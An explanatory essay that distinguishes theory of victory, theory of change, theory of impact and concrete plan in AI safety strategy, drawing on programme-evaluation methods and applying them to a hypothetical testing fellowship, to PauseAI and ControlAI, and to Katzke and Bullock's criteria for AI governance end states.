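# What AI safety researchers and funders mean by theory of victory, theory of change, theory of impact and plan

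## Four terms and the question each one answers

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. The field includes technical researchers who study how AI systems behave and how to control them, policy researchers, advocacy groups that press governments for rules, and philanthropists who fund much of the work. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, singles out three severe risks: a takeover by powerful AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones, wars that grow out of competition over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power in its own hands. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, states the general worry as a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity.

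Work against such risks is hard to justify by measuring its results. A charity that hands out bed nets can count malaria cases a year later, but nobody can count the catastrophes that a research paper or a training course prevented, partly because the most dangerous systems may not exist yet. Forecasts are of limited help. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or equally permanent ruin) explains that forecasters like to start from how often similar events have happened, and there are no past transitions to advanced AI to count. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, skilled forecasters and subject experts still disagreed widely with each other about AI risk after months of debate.

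Funders run into the same difficulty. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote in 2021 that the field could not tell which "intermediate goals" gave a high return, or even which did more good than harm (quoted in Stein-Perlman 2023). Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* told its respondents that an intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" and less specific than a particular intervention. Developing a better malaria vaccine would be an example from global health.

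People in the field can't yet measure the final effect of their work, so they argue for it by describing how something they do now connects to a good outcome later. They call this description a theory of victory, a theory of change, a theory of impact or a plan, and they use the terms loosely. The working definitions below separate the terms by level, meaning whether the description is about the whole field, a programme, a research agenda or a course of action.

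### What each account has to explain

A **theory of victory** is a field-level account of a successful end state and how the world could plausibly reach it. The end state is the lasting condition of the world that would count as a successful transition to advanced AI. Strategy researchers at policy institutes write most of these accounts; Delaney and colleagues call something very similar a "strategic vision". Few detailed accounts exist. Ammann's *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* starts from the shortage of detailed stories in which AI goes well, and Convergence Analysis found less published work on theories of victory than on threat models, which describe how a catastrophe could come about. A critic can attack a theory of victory by showing that the end state would not last, that people would regret it, or that no believable course of events leads there. Most of that criticism has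 to rely on argument and historical comparison, because the transition will happen only once.

A **theory of change** explains how and why one programme's activities should lead to its intended outcomes, and states the assumptions involved. The programme's own staff usually write it, often because a funder asks for one. It depends on the difference between outputs, which are what the programme produces, and outcomes, which are what changes in the world as a result. For example, a fellowship's graduates are an output. If a government office writes better rules because it hired some of them, that is an outcome. Evidence can overturn a theory of change within a few years, for instance if nearly all the graduates take jobs in unrelated fields.

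A **theory of impact** explains how the results of a research agenda would reduce risk or improve important decisions. Researchers write one when they have to choose among questions or defend their choice. Suppose a team is looking for a reliable way to detect when an AI model is lying. In its theory of impact, the team has to say who would use the method and what they would do differently. The theory fails if the team finds the method but no developer or regulator acts on it, or if they would have acted the same way without it. If the team never finds the method, the theory may still have been sound.

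A **concrete plan** is a set of steps with named actors, resources, an order or dates, and what to do if a step fails. It usually comes from the people who intend to carry it out, or from advocates who want a government or company to do so. Some people in the field use the term more loosely. For Stein-Perlman, a plan describes how the relevant actors would behave, and it is good to the extent that trying to carry it out improves important decisions. Stein-Perlman's guide also describes a "playbook", which matches each situation one might observe to its own plan and so comes closer to including a fallback. Concrete plans tend to fail early and visibly, when a named actor refuses or the money runs out. They can also be carried out in full and achieve nothing, because a plan need not include any reason to think that its last step matters.

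| Term | Question it answers | Level | Usual author | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of victory | What would lasting success look like, and how could the world get there? | The whole field | Strategy researchers | The end state is unstable or undesirable, or no plausible path reaches it |
| Theory of change | Why should this programme's activities lead to its intended outcomes? | A programme | Programme staff | The outputs appear and the outcomes do not, or a stated assumption proves false |
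| Theory of impact | If this research succeeds, how does it reduce risk or improve a decision? | A research agenda | Researchers | The results arrive and nobody acts differently, or the difference does not help |
| Concrete plan | Who does what, with what resources, when, and what if a step fails? | A course of action | Those who will act, or who want others to | An actor, resource or date falls through and the fallback fails too |

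An imaginary case shows how the four fit together. Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock of Convergence Analysis consider, as one end state, an international moratorium under which states agree not to develop AI past some threshold. A theory of victory built on it has to explain why rival states would sign it and keep to it for a very long time. Suppose a research group is developing ways to detect large AI training runs from outside a data centre. Its theory of impact might be that states will accept limits they would otherwise refuse once they can check on one another. A fellowship trains future inspectors, and its theory of change depends on someone hiring them. A plan might be for a named ministry to open an inspectorate of forty people by a fixed date, and to borrow staff from the nuclear regulator if it can't recruit enough.

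Any one of these accounts can be right while another is wrong. The fellowship might place every graduate even if the great powers never sign. Or the powers might be ready to sign, but the detection method might turn out to be easy to fool. We can therefore infer little about the moratorium from good evidence for the fellowship's theory of change, and a strong case for the moratorium would not show that this fellowship is useful.

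### Where the words came from

The terms have separate histories, which accounts for some of the confusion. Theory of victory comes from military strategy, where, as Convergence Analysis explains, it describes the conditions for victory and a big-picture strategy for achieving them. The term fits AI safety imperfectly, because a general commands at least some of the forces the strategy requires, while nobody commands the AI safety field or the governments and companies whose choices will matter most. Theory of change comes from programme evaluation, the study of whether social programmes work and why. Theory of impact belongs to research prioritisation, which means deciding which questions deserve a limited supply of researchers. Dafoe (2020), *AI governance*, has the subtitle "opportunity and theory of impact". Research managers outside the field use similar terms. University of Auckland's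 *Impact pathways*, for example, advises academics on planning how their work will move from activity to outcome and then to impact, with policy as one of the routes. "Plan" is an ordinary English word, and its definition here depends mostly on the adjective "concrete".

### Five terms under one heading

The closest thing the field has to a dictionary of these terms is *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), then called the Legal Priorities Project, released it in November 2023 with two companion volumes. The announcement, *Three new reports reviewing research and concepts in advanced AI governance*, recommends it to readers who want more clarity about the field's concepts and how people have used them.

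Most of the review concerns names for AI itself, with 101 definitions across 69 terms. A much shorter part near the end covers the field's words for its own activity. Its table lists five terms under the heading "theories of change": frame, theory of impact, path to impact, theory of change, and theory of victory. Maas fairly describes each as meant to name the link between something people do or propose now and the goal it should eventually serve. But "theory of change" names both the whole family and one of its members, so a reader who finds the phrase in an AI safety document cannot tell from the words alone whether it refers to a programme's causal story or to any strategic story.

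Maas defines a frame, in Stein-Perlman's exact words, as a conceptual orientation that makes some aspects of an issue stand out, including what to pay attention to and what to ignore. Stein-Perlman discusses ten frames for AI strategy and includes "theories of victory" among them, along with "make a plan". Maas's table instead lists frames and theories of victory under one heading, as alternatives. A frame also differs in kind from the other entries because it directs attention but contains no claim that one thing leads to another, so a critic could call it unhelpful but would struggle to call it false.

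The entry for theory of impact goes back to Dafoe. In an earlier draft report, *Components of strategic clarity* (2022), Maas credits Dafoe with an "asset-decision" model, in which research and other work build up assets, such as technical insights or networks of trusted people, that later help someone make an important decision well. Path to impact probably comes from the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, which looks for ways to reduce suffering in the long-term future. The evidence is a match in wording. *Identifying Plausible Paths to Impact and their Strategic Implications* says the institute cannot go on doing research indefinitely and must eventually choose an intervention aimed directly at improving the world, which it calls its "path to impact". The institute used that phrase for what it would do after the research, whereas a theory of impact explains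 how the research itself does good.

The field already had a definition of theory of victory from the year before the review. In late 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, sent a survey to 229 people it had reason to think were knowledgeable about AI governance, and 107 replied. Rethink Priorities asked for each respondent's theory of victory, meaning the main, high-level "plan" they would propose for how humanity could plausibly manage transformative AI and get lasting good outcomes. The quotation marks around "plan" are the survey's own, and they are apt because the definition doesn't require a named actor, a budget or a date. Maas's table has no separate entry for a plan.

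The programme-level meaning of "theory of change" comes from outside AI, but by 2022 Maas was using the phrase for the whole field. *Components of strategic clarity* equates strategic clarity with a grounded theory of change, one that models both the technology and the policy world in detail and produces a roadmap for action. The same draft writes "theory of impact or -victory" as if the two terms were interchangeable, but the 2023 table gives them separate rows.

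Maas's LawAI review also proposes the term "strategic approach" for a cluster of views that includes shared assumptions about the technical and political problem, a broad theory of victory and impact story, a view of history with its analogies, and a set of intermediate goals that lead to near-term interventions. This term is more useful than the table for keeping the levels apart, because it treats the picture of success and the next actions as separate components. People who hold a strategic approach still have to supply the reasoning that connects the two.

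The review doesn't separate the five terms, which is fair because Maas set out to map usage and expressly declined to police it. But it weighs the benefits and drawbacks of different definitions of advanced AI at length, while the strategy terms get only a table and a paragraph. Maas's own argument for caring about definitions applies to the strategy terms too. The Outer Space Treaty banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically placing them in orbit. The system defeated the treaty's purpose while complying with its wording.

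Something similar can happen on a much smaller scale when a funder asks for a theory of change and an applicant explains convincingly how a course produces skilled graduates, but not whether more graduates would make a catastrophe less likely. Both have used the term correctly, but the funder, like anyone else deciding whether to support the work, still needs to know what someone should be able to show when they say their work will make AI go well.

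## Programme evaluation: a theory of change as a testable chain

Programme evaluators have the most fully developed account of what a theory of change is. They ask the people who run a programme to write down, before it starts, how they expect each step to cause the next, so that someone can later check the steps one at a time. These checks can help staff find where a disappointing programme went wrong, and give them better grounds for claiming that a successful one contributed to the outcome.

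In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), Carol Weiss argued that evaluators should get a programme's staff to spell out the theory behind it in fine detail, then collect evidence on its parts. In her view, every policy is a theory, because it claims that if we do A, then B will happen. At the time, American foundations were paying for ambitious anti-poverty projects and wondering how to judge them. Evaluators of earlier projects had measured results such as unemployment, and later how staff delivered the services, but few had examined the assumptions that connected the two.

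Weiss's example is a course that teaches disadvantaged young people job skills and working habits so that they can find work. Weiss divides this seemingly single step from course to job into fifteen "micro-steps". Young people have to hear about the course, sign up, keep attending and learn what the trainers teach. They then have to look for work in a place that has the right kind of jobs, and employers have to hire them. Once hired, they have to do the job well and stay in it.

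The length of the chain helps to explain why such courses usually achieve so little. If each of fifteen steps had an independent 90 per cent chance of going right, all fifteen would go right about 20 per cent of the time. Weiss describes a San Diego programme that policymakers hailed as a great success because, after two years, about 6 per cent more of its participants had jobs than of a control group. Some of that gain had faded after five years.

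Writing out the steps also shows the underlying assumption about what causes the problem. The course makes sense if young people are out of work because they lack skills and habits. If the real cause is a shortage of entry-level jobs, even excellent teaching will change little, and an evaluator who only counted certificates would not notice.

Weiss doesn't ask evaluators to test every link in the chain. Evaluators of stop-smoking programmes check only whether participants stop smoking, because medical researchers established long ago that quitting improves health. Few links in AI safety are as well established, so evaluators in this field usually have more to test.

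### The logical framework and the logic model

An older method already had most of these parts. In 1969 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) asked a consultancy, Practical Concepts Incorporated, to find out what was wrong with its project evaluations. *The Logical Framework* (1979), the consultancy's manual, describes the problems. Project objectives were vague. Managers were reluctant to accept responsibility for results because so much was outside their control. Evaluators had no clear targets, so they judged projects by their own ideas of good and bad, which led to arguments.

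The consultants' remedy was a one-page table with four rows. From bottom to top, the rows are the project's inputs (its resources and activities), its outputs, the purpose of those outputs, and a broader goal that the project serves along with others. The columns give the aim at each level, an indicator of whether the project has reached it, the source of the data, and the assumptions, which are conditions the project needs but can't control. An if-then claim connects each row to the one above it, and the results and assumptions at each level must together be enough to produce the next.

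One example is a project to raise small farmers' rice harvests. An early draft assumes adequate rain. The consultants change this to ten inches of rain between May and October, and advise planners to check the weather records. If the rain has often fallen short, the planners can add irrigation, ask another project to supply it, lower the target or drop the project.

Under the framework, a manager is responsible for producing the outputs, but only has to make a reasonable person's effort to achieve the purpose, because outside events can prevent it. An indicator for one level never counts as evidence for the next. Practical Concepts Incorporated complained that project teams kept citing new school buildings and trained teachers as proof that education had improved.

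American charities later promoted a simpler format, the logic model, which is a table or diagram of what a programme uses, does, produces and changes. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation's *Logic Model Development Guide* (2004) divides it into five boxes for resources, activities, outputs, outcomes and impact. Outcomes are changes in the participants, such as new skills or behaviour, and should appear within six years. Impact is change in organisations, communities or systems after seven to ten years. Those intervals suit a health clinic better than AI safety, because AI changes within months.

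The Kellogg guide acknowledges that evaluators often use "logic model" and "program theory" interchangeably, but it has a separate form for the theory of change, with space for the problem, the community's needs and strengths, the desired results, and outside factors that could help or hinder. Applicants also have to write down which strategies have worked elsewhere and why they should work here. The foundation's staff had found that applicants usually know what they want to do but often fail to connect it with research on what works.

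ILAC's *Contribution Analysis*, a 2008 briefing by the evaluator John Mayne for an agricultural research initiative, draws the distinction more sharply. A typical logic model shows the steps in a programme, while a theory of change also states what must be true for one step to lead to the next and what could prevent it. By that standard, the original logical framework, which had a column for assumptions, is closer to a theory of change than many of the simpler diagrams that followed it.

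### A worked example: training people to test AI models

A fellowship might train people to test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Its designers begin with the long-term outcome they want, which is for developers to fix serious faults before releasing a model. They then ask what has to happen just before that. Developers can't fix a fault unless someone finds and reports it. Test teams will go on missing some faults unless they hire more skilled people, which they can't do unless such people exist and apply. This is the first point at which the designers can act themselves, by training people.

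The fellowship's designers can use the same reasoning to set its size and budget. The rice planners worked out how much more a farmer had to earn, then how much rice that would take, and so on down to the cost. Suppose the designers think that test teams need six more people than the teams would otherwise find, and expect 15 per cent of trainees to fill that gap. The fellowship then needs 40 places, which at $30,000 each would cost $1.2 million.

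Within a year of the course, employers have hired 16 of the 40 as testers. Ten of the 16 would have found such a job anyway, so six are additional. The logic model, with these results filled in, looks like this:

| Component | The fellowship |
|---|---|
| Inputs | $1.2 million, instructors, access to AI models and computing power |
| Activities | Select fellows, teach testing methods, supervise practice projects |
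| Outputs | 40 people complete the training |
| Short-term outcome | Employers hire 16 of them as testers within a year, 6 of whom would not otherwise have found such work |
| Long-term outcome | Test teams find serious faults they would have missed, and developers fix them before release |

A reader can go through the whole table without learning why any row should lead to the next. The assumptions supply the reasons, and each one suggests a check:

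- The fellows did not already have the skills. Staff can set the same kind of test at the beginning and the end of the course.
- The course teaches what the job requires. Employers can grade the fellows' practice reports alongside their own testers' reports, without knowing who wrote which.
- Employers have vacancies and money, and lack only good applicants. Staff can find out how long testing jobs stay open.
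- New testers stay in the job and spend their time on testing. A survey after two years would show whether they do.
- Extra testers find faults that the existing team would miss. The team can log who found each fault and whether anyone else had spotted it.
- Managers act on the findings even when that delays a release. The same log can record what happened to each fault.

The assumption about vacancies matters most for the figure of six. If employers have a fixed number of jobs and plenty of good applicants, each additional fellow takes a job that another capable tester would have had, so the programme changes six careers without making the test teams stronger. Weiss noticed the same problem in the neighbourhood projects, which could not create many jobs. They could only move people to the head of the queue for existing jobs, perhaps ahead of others who then went without.

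The fellowship costs $30,000 per graduate, $75,000 per hire and $200,000 per additional hire. All three figures are accurate, but a funder who wants to know what the money changed needs the last one. None of the six assumptions covers whether better testing brings the end state any closer.

### Claiming an effect without a control group

The fellowship can count its 16 hires, but it can only estimate that ten fellows would have found jobs anyway. The usual way to make such an estimate is an experiment. The fellowship could pick 80 suitable applicants, draw lots for the 40 places, and compare the two groups a year later. Even a perfect lottery would not settle the question with groups this small. If 16 of the fellows and 10 of the other applicants got jobs, the difference would be 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20 points.

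Mayne designed contribution analysis for programmes where a useful experiment isn't possible. Evaluators use it to judge whether it is reasonable to conclude that the programme made a difference, which is a more modest question than how much of a result the programme caused. According to ILAC, the evaluator needs four kinds of evidence. The theory of change has to be plausible, and at least some of the main people involved have to accept it. The programme has to have carried out its activities. The expected chain of results has to have occurred. And the evaluator has to assess whatever else could have produced those results.

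The work is iterative. The evaluator settles on the causal question, writes out the theory with its risks, and gathers the evidence that already exists. This gives a first version of what Mayne calls the contribution story, with some strong links and some weak ones. The evaluator then looks for new evidence on the weak links and revises the story.

For the fellowship, the main rival explanations are a general boom in hiring and the fellows' earlier experience. An evaluator could find out which fellows had job offers before the course, ask employers why they hired the fellows, and track applicants who narrowly missed a place. If a quarter of those applicants also became testers, that would support the estimate of ten additional hires. They were probably somewhat weaker candidates, though, so the comparison would probably overstate the course's effect. A small error in the estimate greatly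 changes the cost per additional hire. If 13 of the 16 would have found jobs anyway, each additional hire cost $400,000. If only seven would have, each cost about $133,000.

According to Mayne's *Making causal claims* (2012), an analysis of this kind can establish that a programme was a "contributory cause", meaning a necessary part of a package of factors that together were enough to bring about the result. For the six additional fellows, the package might consist of a vacancy, some talent and the course. The other ten needed only the vacancy and the talent.

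The argument is weaker for steps further from the programme. The fellowship's staff control the teaching, have some direct influence on what their graduates do next, and have only a faint, indirect influence on whether a developer delays a release. In ILAC's example of a vaccination campaign, evaluators may only need to show that people received the vaccine, because earlier campaigns have established its effects. The fellowship has no comparable finding to rely on, so proof that 40 people finished the course would leave nearly all of its theory untested.

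The method counts agreement among the people involved as evidence for a contribution story. This evidence deserves suspicion because those people often share an interest in a flattering story. The main protection is the search for rival explanations, so an analysis that skimps on it is worth little.

### PauseAI and ControlAI

Finding a control group is even harder for advocacy groups, since there is only one British Parliament and there would be only one set of treaty talks. Two groups that want to stop development of the most powerful AI have published enough of their reasoning for outsiders to examine it.

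PauseAI is a volunteer movement that wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. Its *Theory of Change* describes two routes to a halt. In the first, public pressure leads politicians to open treaty negotiations. In the second, lobbying persuades a company or a government to close a bottleneck in the supply of AI chips. Nearly all of these chips depend on Nvidia's designs, TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. The group itself recruits, protests, lobbies and informs the public.

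PauseAI's account has the right structure, because it starts with an outcome, explains why it hasn't happened yet, and works back to what volunteers can do. But it has no indicators or dates, and some of its claims are hard to reconcile. PauseAI writes that a lack of public support is not the problem, since most people already want AI to slow down, yet it expects protests to help by increasing public support. It also writes that politicians who understood the risks might still refuse to slow down, for economic and strategic reasons, yet it treats their lack of information and emotional understanding as the core issue. There may be a good answer, for instance that existing supporters are too quiet to worry politicians. An evaluator would ask PauseAI to write that answer down, because it would change what the protests have to achieve.

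PauseAI cites the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as evidence that a treaty is possible. These cases show that states sometimes give up a harmful technology, but they are weaker evidence about one that, on PauseAI's own account, promises great commercial and strategic power to whoever leads. The supply-chain route is based on a real concentration of production, but a halt in new chips would not switch off the ones already in data centres, and it is unclear why a supplier would forgo the sales.

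ControlAI has a shorter chain and better data. The campaign group's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Gabriel Alfour devised the group's current strategy, which has four steps: attention, information, persuasion and action. Alfour (2026) explains in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* that the group gets politicians' attention with cold emails, informs them in personal briefings, and skips persuasion on the grounds that people already care about staying alive. By February 2026, after little more than a year, the group had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers, and 112 had supported its campaign. Alfour also credits the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords in January.

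The figures are good evidence for the early links in the chain. Policy experts had warned that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction and binding regulation, but these 112 evidently did. The figures are weaker evidence that persuasion is unnecessary, because the lawmakers who answer a cold email may be the ones who already worry about AI. An evaluator would want to know how many lawmakers the group had written to.

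A commenter on the post counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the supporters. The others sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. The commenter pointed out that 33 MPs had signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots that same month, so the 35 signatures may partly reflect a general unease about AI that ControlAI did not create. In the statement, the supporters warn that superintelligence would compromise security and ask for binding regulation, but not for a ban. Alfour replied that the post was not an impact report and was meant only to show that the experts had been wrong.

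Another commenter argued that attention and information may be enough to get a signature on a vague statement, but a law that stops companies from making a lot of money requires people to accept the worldview behind it. If so, ControlAI has only postponed the persuasion step. Alfour replied that the group wants a series of publicly verifiable political actions, each harder and more important than the last. These would make good indicators if they had numbers and dates attached.

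A harder action came within months. In September, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* on bills to ban superintelligence in both the United States and Britain. A week later, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the British ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach.

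It is hard to judge how much ControlAI contributed to this, because others were also pressing for AI laws. That same month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body with real powers (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). A contribution analysis would look at what lawmakers did about AI before and after they were briefed, and compare them with similar colleagues who were never briefed.

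| Group | Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Protests and outreach raise public support | Weak: mentions of good press coverage, without figures |
| PauseAI | Public support leads politicians to open treaty talks | None offered |
| PauseAI | Treaty talks end in a worldwide pause | Weak: two earlier bans, as analogies |
| PauseAI | Lobbying closes the supply of chips | Weak: few suppliers, but no sign that one would agree |
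| ControlAI | Cold emails lead to briefings | Strong: more than 150 lawmakers briefed |
| ControlAI | Briefings lead to public support | Fairly strong: 112 supporters, but no comparison group |
| ControlAI | Public support leads to action in Parliament | Some: two debates, and a later letter with several possible causes |
| ControlAI | Action in Parliament leads to a ban | None yet: the government rejected a ban in September 2026 |

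### Evaluators' complaints about their own method

Evaluators have seen these tools misused for decades. *Logical Frameworks* (Gasper, 2000) reviewed the framework's record in foreign aid, where most funders had made it compulsory. Staff filled the boxes with relevant-sounding information without checking that one thing led to another. They then never updated the table, a habit known as "lock-frame", and overlooked effects outside the stated objectives. A British aid official admitted in 1994 that colleagues usually filled in the boxes at the last minute to secure funding, which is too late for the theory to guide the project's design.

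Defenders replied that the format was better than nothing, since objectives had been even vaguer before. Germany's aid agency tried a more thorough fix, bringing the people concerned together in workshops to map a problem and its causes and derive the project from the map. Many found that their plans improved, but the workshops tended to become rituals, and staff treated the resulting plans as blueprints. Gasper concludes that such a simple format needs skilled users who also know when not to use it.

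Evaluators often fail to test the assumptions. *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice* (Birckmayer and Weiss, 2000) examined six published evaluations of the kind Weiss had recommended and found that it was not always clear how their data related to the programme's theory. In at least one case, though, the approach had identified unnecessary parts of a programme, which a count of final results would probably not reveal. In *Theory-Based Evaluation*, Rogers looked back a decade after a 1997 chapter by Weiss and found that programme theory was commonly used, but often in simplistic ways.

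A programme can also work in several ways, which a single row of boxes doesn't show. Weiss gives the example of counselling, which may help a young woman because she understands her situation better, because she takes the counsellor as a role model, or because the counsellor knows about jobs. Evaluators should follow several such routes, and drop one only when the evidence shows that its effects have stopped. They can also redraw the diagram, since the W.K. Kellogg Foundation describes a logic model as a snapshot of a programme at one moment. But staff who rewrite a theory after seeing the results can make any outcome look expected. Keeping dated versions would let a funder see what they had changed.

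Some of Weiss's own doubts are harder to answer. Publishing one's assumptions can be politically damaging, as it would be for a lobbying group that named the officials it hoped to win over. A theory may be so loose that any data fit it, unless the people who wrote it also state what they do not assume. And a success may depend on local conditions that nobody measured, so ControlAI's results in London may not carry over to Washington.

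Evaluators are still making these complaints fifty years later. *Theories of Change in Reality* (Koleros, Adrien and Tyrrell, 2024) collects short essays by nearly thirty evaluators, including one titled "How to ensure no-one uses your theory of change". The evaluation scholar Nicoletta Stame praises the book for criticising people who adopt the vocabulary but keep the old top-down habits and think only within the bounds of their own project. Thinking this narrowly is a particular problem in AI safety, because nobody has the job of making sure that all the projects together are enough. In the logical framework, a more senior manager does this, since each project is just one of the conditions for the goal in the top row. Without such a manager, a field full of well-tested programmes could still lack something that success requires.

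## Theory of victory: the case for starting from the end state

To notice what the field's programmes leave out, people need a description of success to compare them with. In a 2022 online post, a newcomer to the idea tried to say what such a description should contain. They defined a theory of victory as an account of what had to happen in the best 5 per cent, 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent of possible futures for some problem.

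The post sketched theories of victory for climate change and factory farming. In the first, research makes clean energy abundant, rich countries export the technology, and surplus power runs machines that remove carbon from the air. In the second, vegan food becomes cheaper and tastier than meat, which weakens political resistance to animal welfare laws. The author found these much easier to write than a theory for AI. A better battery is clearly good, but people who study AI risk disagree about whether almost any given action helps or harms.

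Luke Muehlhauser corrected the definition in a comment. He uses the term for outcomes that count as success, whether those are the best 5 per cent of possibilities or the best 20. His theory of victory for climate change would cover more likely outcomes than his theory for AI, because he thinks success with AI is less likely. The post's author accepted the point and amended the post.

The two definitions can pick out very different futures, depending on the chance of a good transition to advanced AI. If that chance is 30 per cent, someone who studies only the best 5 per cent of futures ignores five-sixths of the successful ones, probably including the easiest to reach. If it is 2 per cent, most of the best 5 per cent are failures, and a "theory of victory" could describe one of them. The percentile definition's standard of success falls as the odds get worse, whereas Muehlhauser's stays fixed,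 so people who disagree about the odds can still agree on what they are trying to bring about.

### Why settle the aim first

The fullest argument for settling the aim early comes from military writers. American war colleges teach that a strategy matches ends with ways (courses of action) and means (the tools for carrying them out). Roberts (2020), in *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue*, objects that planners can line up all three without explaining why the actions should produce the end. Nobody can test an unstated theory, which may turn out on examination to be a slogan such as "peace through strength" or a hope about how the enemy will behave. Roberts calls a strategy of this kind "nothing more than a loose collection of initiatives and misplaced hope".

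Hoffman (2020), in *The Missing Element in Crafting National Strategy*, applies the same test to American wars. In Afghanistan in 2002 and Iraq in 2003, the United States arguably had a narrow theory of how to win the fighting, but it lacked a broader account of how military victory would lead to the political result it wanted. The Cold War policy of containment did have such an account, because it rested on the diplomat George Kennan's judgement that the Soviet system would decay from within. Hoffman picked the cases in hindsight. In one of them, the Reagan administration never wrote down a clear theory for its policy towards the Soviet Union, yet many people credit that policy with ending the Cold War. So an unwritten theory can work, although outsiders can't check it in advance.

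The word "victory" suggests an enemy, and Hoffman prefers "theory of success" for national strategies, which rarely aim to defeat anyone. That name would also suit AI safety better, but a theory of success would be no easier to develop, because it still has to explain how the actions lead to the end state.

In *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (2024), Katzke and Bullock of Convergence Analysis apply the argument to AI. They compare the field to a beginner at chess, who can study every opening trap separately or learn one arrangement of pieces that is safe against most of them. They suggest that it may likewise be easier to work towards one well-described state of the world than to prevent many catastrophes one by one. The analogy favours their case, because chess players have tested their openings in many games, whereas no one has tested an end state for AI.

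Their argument about coherence is stronger. People guarding against different dangers can undo one another's work. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026), a survey of ideas about life after artificial general intelligence, people who mainly fear extreme misuse of AI will tolerate more concentrated power, while those who fear that one group will lock in its values permanently want power spread out. Both camps could succeed on their own terms and leave the world no safer. They are more likely to notice the conflict if each has to describe the world it hopes to reach.

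Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) argues against the alternative of dealing with the most urgent problems one at a time, because the transition will bring many huge problems at once and some of the remedies conflict. For example, faster AI progress might cure diseases sooner but would leave less time to improve security and cooperation. Without some idea of where society should be heading, people have no good way to choose between the two.

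Forethought proposes aiming for a "viatopia", an intermediate state from which people could go on to reach an excellent future, much as lost hikers might make for higher ground. It prefers this to a blueprint of the perfect society because past utopias tend to look horrible to later generations. Its provisional list of features includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk and good ways of settling disagreements. Few people would reject any of these, but the list does not yet settle the question about speed, because abundance is a reason to hurry and low risk is a reason to wait. A description of success can guide such a choice only if its features are ranked.

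### What Katzke and Bullock require

Katzke and Bullock use five criteria: two for the end state (which they call an "endgame"), two for the strategy for reaching it, and one for the whole.

The end state must bring existential security, meaning that the risk of an AI catastrophe becomes negligible and stays so for a very long time. Reducing the risk to a small but constant level is not enough, because it accumulates. In its earlier guide to scenario planning, Convergence Analysis calculates that a 1 per cent risk each year adds up to about 63 per cent over a century (1 − 0.99^100).

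Katzke and Bullock ask for an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. The lower end of that range looks too lenient. If the risk is constant, an expected time to failure of 500 years means a 0.2 per cent risk each year and an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe within a century. The earlier guide suggests requiring the yearly risk to keep falling, which is a better test. If the risk started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth each year, the total risk would level off just below 10 per cent.

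This criterion rules out some existing arrangements. Katzke and Bullock do not count mutual deterrence as existential security, even though no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, because deterrence depends on leaders behaving rationally.

The end state must also keep humanity's options open. A world government that prevented every AI catastrophe and could never be removed would be secure, but it might lock everyone into a miserable or merely mediocre future. Katzke and Bullock would like people to have a long time to work out what relationship they want with AI.

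The strategy has to be plausible, which excludes the hope that every leading AI company will voluntarily stop at once. It also has to prescribe action, which excludes relying on some unforeseen technical barrier to halt AI progress for good, since nobody can work towards that.

Finally, the theory should be robust, meaning that it meets the other four criteria in every plausible scenario. A scenario is a combination of uncertain facts, such as how soon advanced AI arrives and how hard it is to control. Katzke and Bullock doubt that any single route will pass, so they expect a robust theory to be a set of conditional instructions, with different end states and strategies for different scenarios. This criterion is hard to meet because there can be so many scenarios. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues in which 14 uncertain factors combined to give more than 15 million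 scenarios, which the researchers reduced to four using expert forecasts. The robustness of a theory that covers those four depends on the accuracy of the forecasts, and the guide itself warns against relying on experts' predictions about AI.

Katzke and Bullock discuss two candidates besides the international moratorium. An "AI leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system or AI-equipped agency, would use its superior power to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI system. Under defensive acceleration, governments would favour protective technologies, such as better cybersecurity, so that defence stays ahead of attack.

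The essay does not choose between the three candidates, and each has a weakness. A moratorium would need more international cooperation than the world has ever managed. One reader of the essay added that a moratorium might not stay secure, because if algorithms keep improving, a laptop may eventually be able to run a dangerous system. A permanent limit would then have to cover personal computers as well as data centres. The leviathan could enforce its rules without much cooperation, but people might be unable to correct a mistake in its design, and nobody has settled who should build it. Defensive acceleration closes off the fewest future options, but profit-seeking companies have little reason to put defence first.

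Two of the criteria also conflict. An authority strong enough to keep the world safe for a thousand years would be very hard to replace. Katzke and Bullock acknowledge this when they discuss a "bounded" leviathan that humans could overrule, since malicious or foolish people might do so. The essay leaves open how much security to give up for how much freedom to change course, so anyone who uses the criteria to rank candidates will have to decide.

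### What the field's own members proposed

Two years earlier, 107 people had answered the Rethink Priorities survey, which included a question about their theories of victory. Räuker and Aird, who ran it, hoped to reduce the uncertainty about intermediate goals that Muehlhauser had described. His employer, Open Philanthropy, commissioned the project. Räuker and Aird also asked respondents how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, which other goals they would add, how likely an existential catastrophe from AI was, and when transformative AI would arrive.

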